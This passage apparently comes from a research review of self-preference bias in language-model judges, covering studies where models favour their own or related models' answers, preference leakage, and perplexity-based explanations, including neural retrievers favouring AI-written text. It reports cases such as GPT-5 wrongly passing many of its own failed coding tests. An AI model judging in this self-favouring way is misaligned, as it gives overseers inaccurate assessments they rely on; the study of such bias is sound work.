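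The models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. They were also better judges, so much of their self-preference could be justified. To check, Chen and colleagues looked only at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own maths solution in such a pair, that solution was correct 97% of the time.

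That figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If a strong model's answer is the right one in 95 of 100 such pairs, the model would be right 95% of the time by always choosing its own answer, without reading either one.

Cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right are more informative. In these, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% on MMLU. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, and found that it was generally greater in stronger models, most clearly on these two tasks. They contrast the 86% with the 55% of all maths comparisons in which Qwen chose its own answer. But the 55% includes pairs where both answers were right and the judge could reasonably call a tie, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

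Repeated mistakes could also explain harmful self-preference. A model that got a problem wrong may make the same mistake when it compares the two solutions, and so prefer its own wrong answer. It might have preferred that answer just as strongly if another model had written it.

### When the judge does not know the answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of the reported bias arises because model judges are bad at evaluating responses to questions they could not answer themselves.

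A judge can appear to favor its own answers even when authorship has no effect on its choices, because the questions it has to guess on are the ones it got wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's in 100 pairs, each with exactly one right answer. Its own answer is right in 80 pairs, and because it can solve those problems, it picks itself all 80 times. It can't solve the other 20, so it guesses and picks its own wrong answer 10 times. It has then chosen itself 90 times when it should have done so 80 times, and its rate of harmful self-preference is 10 out of 20, or 50%.

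Roytburg and colleagues correct for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The right answer stays in the comparison. If the judge picks the other model's wrong answer in 10 of the 20 cases, it has shown no self-preference. If it picks its own 13 times and the other model's 10 times, the excess is 3 in 20, or 15 percentage points. In the actual experiments they used the probability that the judge assigned to each vote instead of counting votes:

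excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

They applied this correction to four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues, a study of news summaries by Panickssery and colleagues, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used other models' verdicts as its standard of quality. The table gives some of the results. The rates for other models' answers are calculated from the two figures Roytburg and colleagues publish for each judge.

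| Judge | Task | Picked its own worse answer | Picked another model's worse answer | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 54% | 34% | +20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 21% | 25% | −4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62% | 43% | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65% | 42% | +23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | MMLU | 43% | 42% | +1 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47% | 70% | −23 |

On average, the correction removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

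The reductions vary widely between judges. The average appears to be a simple mean of the percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the judge preferred the other model's wrong answer to its own. For Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, the reduction was 167%. Such cases offset smaller reductions for judges like Llama 3.3 70B, which kept about a third of its original rate on the same test. The results for strong judges also depend on few questions, only 20 for Qwen2.5 72B in maths, because strong models make few mistakes.

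Another model's answer could also be wrong in a more obvious way than the judge's. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers from other models that were wrong in the same way as the judge's, and got consistent but less precise results. So agreement on the final answer does not seem to explain the remaining self-preference. On open-ended tasks such as summaries, though, other models decided which answer was worse, and their preferences may have affected the results.

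The correction also affects the evidence on whether step-by-step reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and least when the judge was a model trained to reason at length. After applying their correction, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from step-by-step prompting, and some Qwen judges showed more self-preference with it. These findings could both be true, because reasoning may help a judge reject wrong answers from any model, which would lower both rates in the table and leave the excess unchanged.

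### Pairs of equal quality

Many questions people ask chatbots have no single right answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for pairs of answers that were about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were no more than 0.25 apart. Human experts agreed with this classification in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases.

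Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equally good ones by other models. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as self-preference only if the judge picked its own answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second. They subtracted a baseline from the rate of such choices. The baseline was how often the judge picked a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

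Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no significant difference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the largest positive difference, picking its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest negative difference, picking its own answer in 19% of pairs against a baseline of 42%.

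Subtracting Yang and colleagues' baseline corrects for position bias, but it does not remove general preferences for style or length, although they maintain that it does. The designated answer in each pair is chosen arbitrarily, so a judge with a firm preference in every pair would pick it in both orders about half the time, whatever style the judge favored. A judge that always picked the first answer would never pick the designated one in both orders. The baseline therefore measures how consistent a judge is.

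The method does not separate self-preference from the general appeal of a model's answers. If all twenty judges favored LongCat's style, LongCat would pick its own answers well over half the time, and the method would count this as self-preference. Claude's negative result could similarly mean that models in general favor its answers less than their scores suggest. To rule out general appeal, Yang and colleagues would have needed to check how the other judges ruled on the same pairs.

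A difference near zero does not always mean that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own answer in both orders in 0.7% of pairs, almost the same as its baseline. But it almost never chose the same answer in both orders, whoever wrote it, so the test could not have detected any preference it had.

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which judges chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those five choices decided the winner. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the strongly biased models.

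### The same answer before different judges

Ansari and colleagues avoid the need for equally good answers by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. For each question, they take the average rank that the other seven judges gave a model's answer and subtract the rank the model gave it:

rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

First place is rank 1, so a positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. An answer's quality does not raise this number, because every judge saw the same text. Each judge also had to use all eight ranks, so a lenient judge could not rank every answer highly.

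In the table, the two columns of average ranks follow from the win rates and biases that Ansari and colleagues report.

| Model | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
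| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually ranked its own answers first or second, while the other judges ranked them in the middle.

Opus's moderate bias is close to the largest it could have shown, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place. The small positive values for the two Qwen models may come from poor judging rather than self-preference. A judge that has trouble telling good answers from bad ones will rank all of them nearer the middle, which improves the rank of its own weak answers. This can't explain the results for Opus or GPT-5.6 Terra, because the same kind of error would have lowered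 the rank of their strong answers.

Each judge also scored the answers out of five. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of its competitors' answers. It seems to have marked its own answers strictly and other models' answers even more strictly.

The bias barely changed when Ansari and colleagues removed the list of marking criteria. It was smaller, about 0.6 places, when the eight models held simulated patient consultations and then ranked each other's conversations. Judges generally ranked longer answers higher, but a preference for length shared by all eight judges would cancel out in the subtraction and could not by itself produce the bias.

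On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, which means they placed them above 17 percentage points more of their competitors. This is much larger than the own-model premium of about two points that Żatuchin found when models chose between AI and human text. Żatuchin's judges were from 2024 or earlier and the tasks were very different, so it is unclear whether newer models prefer their own text more strongly. Comparing AI answers directly may simply make small differences in style or approach matter more.

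Ansari and colleagues had not finished having doctors review the answers, so the other seven judges are the only benchmark for quality. If GPT-5.6 Sol writes and ranks clinical answers by the same standard, it will rank its own highly, but it would also favour similar answers from another model or a doctor. Comparing judges shows that Sol ranks its own answers unusually high, but can't show whether it would rank the same answers lower if another author had written them.

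*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each choose the 20 items they considered most useful for building a story from a list of 200. The items were ready-made sentences describing an event, character, setting or style, so no selection contained anything the model had written. Each model made 30 selections, and all ten then scored the resulting 300 without knowing which model had made them. The models' tastes still differed enough that a simple program comparing the selections could identify the model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

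Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average than they gave others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave most selections one of two neighbouring scores. A judge that gives almost everything a 6 also gives its own weak selections a 6, so it appears to favour itself when other judges score those selections lower.

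Because dropping two judges could have skewed the result, Chae and colleagues also analysed all ten, allowing the amount of self-preference to differ between judges. They again found no significant average effect, but the judges varied widely, so some may favour their own selections while others disfavour them. The contrast with the medical answers suggests that self-preference depends heavily on how a model writes or argues, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

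### Favour for related models

A judge may also favour models related to it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a larger and a smaller model from each of four 2024 families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared the four families' answers to 194 prompts, two at a time and in both orders, and no judge scored an answer it had written. The table shows the share of support each family received, with a split verdict counting as half.

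| Family | From its own family's judge | Average from the other three judges | Difference in points | Average its own judge gave the other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 48.6% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 46.0% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 50.1% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 48.6% |

Awuni and colleagues compare a judge's support for its own family with other judges' support for that same family, much as Ansari and colleagues do with single answers. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families by the same amount, 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would make the Qwen judge look strongly biased, with 62% for Qwen and 46% for the rest, and the Yi judge look unbiased. Awuni and colleagues avoid that comparison because support for Qwen's answers was also high among the other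 judges, and support for Yi's was low.

The average across the four families was 6.7 points. This is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that relies on a model judge. The average may be an underestimate, because in 55% of pairs the judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, and those pairs count as ties.

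Awuni and colleagues also had three researchers judge 400 of the pairs, and excluded one researcher under quality criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, so their shared verdicts are a rough check of quality. Adding those verdicts to the analysis did not reduce the effect, but accounting for how predictable each answer was to the model judge reduced it by 61%.

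Other studies have found family preference by different methods. Awuni and colleagues report that Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) found it after adjusting statistically for answer quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found it in judges that mark answers against a list of criteria.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for model judges in several languages, is the most careful check on newer judges. It measures how much more a judge prefers a related model than human raters do, then subtracts the same excess in six unrelated judges. GPT-5 favoured an early version of GPT-4 by 11.0 points and favoured GPT-4o-mini by 5.3. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points, so one judge's preference for a related model can be as large as another judge's preference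 for itself.

Other recent results are smaller or harder to interpret. In *GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks for simulated users, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored the same agents. On a seven-point scale, Opus gave higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for others. With only two judges, this could mean that Opus favoured Claude agents, that GPT-5.5 disfavoured them, or both. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, but this had little effect on how the models compared.

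Researchers have not always found family preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used a correction similar to *PRIMEAPE*'s, subtracting both human scores and the scores of unrelated judges, and found no effect for Llama, Qwen3 or Sarvam-M, a model from an Indian developer. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored AI-written explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Each gave its own family a relative advantage on one measure, but on the other GPT-5.4 was slightly harder on its own family than Gemini was. Family preference seems to depend on the family and the task, so a developer who finds none in one judge can't assume that other judges have none.

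### Preference leakage

Models from different developers can be related. Developers often train a new model on an existing model's answers because this is cheaper than paying people to write answers. If the existing model later judges the new one, it may favour the new model's answers. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage.

An older model can favour a new model trained on its answers without recognising the new model. Suppose the older model tends to answer in numbered steps and end with a warning. The new model learns to do the same. When the older model judges, it rewards numbered steps and warnings, just as it would if a person had written them. The new model may also have learned the older one's factual mistakes, which the judge would then accept as correct.

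Favour for a related model is therefore hard to interpret as loyalty. If rewriting the new model's answers in a different style removed the advantage, the judge was probably responding to style. If an unrelated model could gain the same advantage by imitating that style, the relationship between the models would not be needed to explain it. Preference leakage also makes neutral judges harder to find, because a judge from a different developer may have supplied some of the training data for the model it is judging.

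### A preference that all the judges share

The best of these methods compare a judge with other judges, so they can't detect a bias that all the judges share. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini score texts that models had translated into another language and back. It compared each judge's score for its own model's text with the average of the other two judges' scores and found only a very small self-preference, enough to move the final average score by about 0.01. But *M-GATE* notes that this comparison would miss a preference for typical AI phrasing shared by all three judges.

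These methods can show that a judge favours itself or its relatives, but they cancel out any preference for AI text that all the judges share. Suppose every judge adds ten points to any answer that sounds like a language model. A judge's own answer then gains ten points from that judge and ten from each of the others, so the difference between their scores does not change. Detecting a general preference for AI requires including human text among the candidates. In the medical study, models wrote all eight answers, so the results would look the same even if every judge would have ranked a doctor's answer last.

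## Whether familiarity and low perplexity account for the preference

According to the familiarity explanation, model judges overrate AI text because it is predictable to them. In its strongest form, this explanation implies that authorship has no effect on a judge's choice between two texts once their quality and their predictability to that judge are accounted for. That would fit Żatuchin's finding of a large shared preference for AI text and a tiny additional preference for a model's own text, since GPT-4's advertisement may be almost as predictable to Llama as to GPT-4. It would also fit the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, most of which disappeared when they accounted for predictability.

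Judges may reward predictable text because predictability is a reasonable clue to quality. Developers train chatbots towards answers that people rated highly, so the answers a chatbot is likely to give are often good. An answer may also be unlikely because its subject was rare in the model's training data. If so, the bias comes from relying on predictability too much.

### Predictability and verdicts on chatbot answers

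*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested this explanation on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with a user's question, answers from two models and a human verdict. Eight of the models in that collection, all from 2023 or earlier, judged the pairs in both orders.

GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues measure bias as the gap between these rates, which is 0.52 for GPT-4.

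Noisy votes alone can produce a gap of that size. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and voters get one pair in ten wrong. They will vote against GPT-4 in 18 pairs, but its answer was better in nine of those. A perfect judge would agree with almost every vote for GPT-4 and only half the votes against it, which gives a bias score of 0.49. The measure therefore exaggerates bias in strong models.

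The perplexity test does not depend on that measure. For each judge, Wataoka and colleagues computed the perplexity of both answers given the user's question and sorted the pairs into bins by the difference. Within each bin, they counted how often the judge picked answer A and how often people did. For example, if a judge picked A in 70% of the pairs where A was much more predictable, and people picked it in 55%, the extra 15 points would suggest that the judge gives predictability too much weight.

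Four of the judges (two sizes of Vicuna, Koala and a model built on Pythia) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. When Wataoka and colleagues separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not, these four judges chose answers of similar predictability at similar rates in both groups. The judges' own answers were also more predictable to them on average. These results would make self-preference a by-product of a general preference for predictable text.

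Dolly and StableLM, the other two judges in this test, fit the pattern less well. Wataoka and colleagues could not include GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because they could not obtain its perplexities. They also tested several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which judged only answers written by others. These models also favoured predictable answers more than people did. Neither self-recognition nor favouring their own work could be the reason, because they had written none of the answers.

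### What the correlation leaves open

Wataoka and colleagues measured perplexity but did not change it. Predictable answers may also be plainer, better organised or closer to the standard form of a chatbot's reply, and a judge could be responding to any of these qualities. Comparing the judge's preferences with human votes on answers in the same perplexity bin controls only for merits that the voters noticed and cared about.

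One of the study's judges, a Pythia-based model, overvalued predictable answers, and its own answers were more predictable to it, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. Noisy votes lower a weak model's score and raise a strong model's, so this is not a clean counterexample. But it shows that a judge can favor predictable text without having a visible preference for its own.

An example of GPT-4's bias from Wataoka and colleagues suggests that predictability may not be the only factor. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it could not see the user's surroundings. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that an advanced model may judge answers by how well they follow the policies it has learned. Such answers will usually also be predictable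 to the model, so a correlation between perplexity and preference can't separate the two explanations.

### Rewriting answers into one style

*Beyond the Surface* comes closer to an experiment on familiarity, because it changes the wording of the answers. It measures bias as the rate at which a judge picks its own answers minus the rate at which a panel of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) picks them. In one comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answers 52.3% of the time and the panel picked them 54.5% of the time, so Qwen showed no self-preference by this measure.

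People checked the panel on 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. The people preferred the large model's answer in 63 pairs and the panel preferred it in 66, but the two chose the same answer in only 74. Two judges with those overall rates would agree on about 54 pairs by chance. The panel is therefore a better guide to averages than to single answers.

*Beyond the Surface* tested the effect of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, and removing DeepSeek-V3 from the panel. The table gives the bias, in percentage points, for the cases the paper describes.

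| Judge | New style | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat version | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat version | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

The bias fell by between 30% and 61%. Most of the evidence comes from the two small models, because the large Qwen model's drop from 2.0 to 1.2 is a difference of only four verdicts across 500 questions.

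This supports the idea that much of self-preference depends on wording, but it does not isolate the effect of perplexity, which *Beyond the Surface* did not measure here. Rewriting probably makes the two answers more equally predictable, but it also hides phrases by which a judge might recognise its own work, and it may tidy up a muddled answer. To check that the meaning survived, *Beyond the Surface* plotted numerical summaries of the texts before and after rewriting, and the two sets overlapped. Correcting a sentence would barely change such a plot.

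Another experiment in *Beyond the Surface* kept the same answers but changed the judges. Training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations produced models with biases of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own chat versions, which had different training. The familiarity explanation predicts this, because models trained on the same conversations should find each other's answers more predictable. But they may also have learned the same standards for a good answer, which would make them disagree less.

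### Self-preference among predictable answers

If predictability were the whole explanation, self-preference should disappear when the answers compared have similar perplexity. Pombal and colleagues tested this in a study in which twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria.

Pombal and colleagues used three benchmarks. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with tests, so the correct verdicts are known for both. HealthBench has medical conversations with criteria written by people, and there they used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference.

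The self-preference measure uses only criteria that an answer failed. It is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures, divided by the average rate at which it wrongly passes unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 coding tests that its own programs had failed, or 38%. It wrongly passed unrelated models' failures at an average rate of 1.9%, which gave it a ratio of about 20, by far the highest. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1 on the coding tests. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than four points out of 100.

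GPT-5's failures could be harder to spot than those of weaker models. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still five to twelve times as likely to pass its own failure as the other model's.

They then split the results by the answer's perplexity, its length, and whether the judge, when asked, identified the answer as its own. The perplexity and recognition results cover only the nine judges with publicly available weights, so they exclude GPT-5 and the Claude models. The table's "all answers" column is a plain average of those nine judges' published ratios, so it is only a rough baseline.

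| Benchmark | All answers | Most predictable quarter | Recognised as own | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

Among the most predictable answers, self-preference remained on the coding tests, with a ratio of 1.48, and on HealthBench, with a ratio of 1.03, but disappeared on IFEval. Pombal and colleagues take the two remaining effects as evidence against perplexity as the explanation for self-preference. But the HealthBench effect is tiny, and these nine judges showed almost no self-preference there to begin with. The IFEval result is what the familiarity explanation predicts. The case against that explanation therefore depends mainly on the coding tests, where the 95% interval runs from 1.10 to 2.61.

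The most predictable quarter of answers is also a wide band. It contains most of a judge's own answers, which may cluster at its most predictable end, with other models' answers nearer the least predictable end. Some difference in perplexity would then remain. The other quarters can't resolve this, because they contain too few of the judge's own answers for reliable ratios.

The preference depended more sharply on recognition in the coding results. Judges favoured their own programs when they identified them as theirs, and judged them more harshly than other models' programs when they did not. This does not show that recognition caused the preference. A judge may take a program for its own because it solves the problem as the judge would, and may approve of it for the same reason.

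The ratio also rose with answer length on the coding tests, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 5.32 for the longest. These figures include GPT-5, which had a ratio of 20, so they aren't comparable with the figures for perplexity and recognition. The ratio rose slightly on HealthBench, from 0.96 to 1.10, and showed no steady trend on IFEval. Errors may be easier to miss in a long program, which gives a judge more to check.

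### How both perplexity results can be right

Wataoka and colleagues asked whether judges overvalue predictable text, while Pombal and colleagues asked whether judges overvalue their own text for any other reason, and the answer to both questions can be yes.

Familiarity can also affect judgments more in some tasks than in others. In Chatbot Arena, two answers to a casual question may both be acceptable, and a slight preference for familiar phrasing can decide the winner. A program either passes a test or fails it, but a judge may repeat the mistake it made when writing the program and wrongly mark it as passing. Another model's program could be just as predictable but contain a different mistake, which the judge would catch.

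The results for related models fit this account. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a ratio of 5.97 for its own failed tests and 8.95 for GPT-5's, so it was more lenient towards the related model than towards itself. A special preference for its own text would have produced the reverse. The two models may share blind spots, or GPT-5's errors may be harder to find.

### Search systems that rank AI text higher

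Researchers can use search systems to look for the same preference in models that don't write or converse. A neural retriever converts a query and each passage into lists of numbers, scores each passage by how well its list matches the query's, and returns the highest-scoring passages. Many retrievers are adapted from BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words.

Sunhao Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, reported that neural retrievers rank AI-written passages above human ones with the same meaning, which they called source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with four retrievers and two collections, SciFact and Natural Questions. They mixed human passages with versions that Llama 2 had rewritten and compared how often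 each kind came first. All four retrievers favoured the rewritten passages in both collections. On SciFact, for example, the retriever TAS-B ranked the relevant human passage first for 20.0% of queries and the rewritten one first for 31.7%.

Wang, Dai and colleagues argue in *Perplexity Trap* (2025) that low perplexity causes this bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Higher temperatures raised the text's perplexity, as measured with BERT, but human annotators found little difference in quality. The retriever ANCE gave lower relevance scores to the less predictable versions. Across the temperature settings, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in all three collections tested.

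This is better evidence than a correlation among existing texts, because Wang and colleagues changed the perplexity themselves. But they did so by changing the temperature, which changes word choice, and an odd word may also fit the query less well.

To deal with small differences in meaning, they also used a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity P only from its source S, which is 1 for AI text and 0 for human text. The second stage predicts the relevance score R from that predicted perplexity:

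P = β₁S + remainder

R = β₂ × (predicted P) + remainder

A negative β₂ means that lower perplexity raises the score. Of the 18 estimates (six retrievers on each of three collections), 16 were negative, and 10 of those were statistically significant.

The method assumes that the source of a passage affects its score only through perplexity. With two sources, β₂ is the difference in average score between AI and human passages divided by the difference in their average perplexity. If AI passages score 2 points higher and have perplexity 10 points lower, β₂ is −0.2. It would still be −0.2 if the higher scores came entirely from some other feature of AI prose, such as more specific words. The regression therefore can't establish that perplexity causes the bias.

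### Where retrievers acquire the preference

Wang and colleagues attribute the preference to an overlap between learning to predict words and learning to retrieve. They show in a simplified mathematical model that adjustments that improve one task tend to improve the other, so a retriever would keep a bias toward predictable text from its language training.

Xion and Nejdl tested whether retrievers give higher scores to passages that are more predictable to them, as measured by perplexity. They reattached BERT's word-prediction component to each retriever and used it to compute the perplexity of each human passage and its AI version. If perplexity drove the scores, the passage with lower perplexity should usually have scored higher. It did so about half the time, as expected by chance, or less. For the retriever Contriever on SciFact, the rate was 42.2%.

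This failed test counts against Wang and colleagues' explanation, but the perplexity estimates may have been poor, which would also push the agreement towards 50%. The estimates came from the word-predicting part of the original BERT, applied to representations that later training had changed.

The stronger objection concerns the effect of training. Xion and Nejdl compared Contriever before and after training on queries paired with relevant passages. One source of such pairs is MS MARCO, a large and widely used collection. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the relevant passage of each kind ranked first.

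| Contriever's further training | SciFact, human | SciFact, AI | Natural Questions, human | Natural Questions, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| MS MARCO | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| Human passages from the collection tested | 26.0 | 30.7 | 41.7 | 14.6 |
| AI versions of those passages | 20.0 | 36.0 | 22.1 | 36.7 |

Contriever initially favoured human-written passages. Training it on human-written passages from Natural Questions made this preference much stronger, while training it on MS MARCO reversed it. Since all the versions started from the same language model, a preference for predictable text inherited from that model can't explain these differences by itself.

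Xion and Nejdl conclude that training retrievers on MS MARCO consistently makes them favour AI text. The results from three retrievers they trained on it themselves mostly support this, although one still slightly favoured human passages from Natural Questions. Those three also became much worse at finding relevant passages, so the results for Contriever, for which they used a publicly released version, are more informative.

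In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. Five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured AI passages in all 14 collections tested. Retrievers without such training had mixed preferences. One, SimCSE, favoured human passages in 13 of the 14 collections, but after training on the relevance labels in MS MARCO it favoured AI passages in 13. Most AI passages were shorter than the human ones, but length does not explain the preference of the retrievers trained on relevance labels, because making the AI passages longer did not reverse it.

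Huang and colleagues suggest that a retriever can learn from human writing to treat a certain kind of prose as a sign of relevance, and then apply this to AI text. In MS MARCO, the passages labelled relevant tend to be more predictable than the rest and use slightly more specific words. AI rewrites differ from human passages in the same two ways. Huang and colleagues also found that the average shift in a retriever's representation from human to AI text points in much the same direction as the shift from irrelevant to relevant passages.

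Predictability is part of this account, though perhaps a small one. Over 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, the correlation between perplexity and the relevance score was between −0.02 and −0.03, which explains at most about 0.1% of the variation. That figure understates the importance of predictability when a human passage is ranked against its rewrite, because the two are equally relevant and a slight advantage can decide their order.

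### A preference without a persona

A retriever has no conversational persona and isn't trained to call itself an AI assistant. If it ranks AI text above human text with the same meaning, then a model can prefer AI text without identifying with AI systems. This weakens the argument that chatbots must be identifying with AI systems when they choose GPT-4's advertisements over human ones.

The argument has a gap, because retrievers and chatbots may develop the same preference in different ways. Retrievers seem to learn it from relevance labels, and some favoured human text before they were trained on those labels. The retrieval findings apply to chatbots only if chatbot training contains a similar shortcut. It may well contain one. If the people who rate chatbot answers tend to reward smooth, regular prose, a chatbot could learn to favour such prose wherever it appears. None of these retrieval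 experiments tests that possibility.

*Beyond the Surface* found a self-preference of 25.6 points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B in one comparison, and 0.2 points for the chat version in the corresponding one. The base version had no assistant training, so an assistant persona is unlikely to have caused its preference. But it was choosing between its own answers and another model's, so the result is weak evidence about why a model would favour AI text over human text.

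Identification could still add to the preference in chatbots. Tests of retrievers can't detect this effect because retrievers have no persona to identify with anything. But the tests do show that a preference for AI text is weak evidence of identification when only the texts could have caused it.

### Familiar wording and familiar claims

Perplexity depends on what a text claims as well as how it is worded. A model that has learned that a film came out in 1994 will give a low probability to "1996" as the release year, even if the rest of the sentence is ordinary. A judge that favours predictable text may therefore be favouring text that matches its usual phrasing, its existing beliefs or both.

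In Tan and colleagues' *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, a model's beliefs probably affect which passage it favors, since the passage it writes usually restates them. In Żatuchin's analysis, the bias towards the AI-written passage over the retrieved one averaged 0.595 when the model had written it, 0.555 when a related model had, and 0.393 when a model from another family had. Related models are likely to share many beliefs as well as habits of phrasing. An experimenter could separate the effects of the two by having another model reword the passage without changing its claims, or by having the judging model argue for an answer it would normally reject.

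Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) report a contrasting result in *LLMs are biased evaluators but not biased for retrieval augmented generation* (answering questions from retrieved documents). According to Żatuchin's summary, they found self-preference when the prompt concerned style, but not when the task was to use facts from the passages. This would fit Tan and colleagues' result if Tan's models favoured familiar claims more than familiar wording. Asking a model to focus on facts could then reduce its preference for AI prose without making it more likely to accept a document that contradicts the answer it would give unaided.

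## Whether models recognise their own writing, and prefer it for that reason

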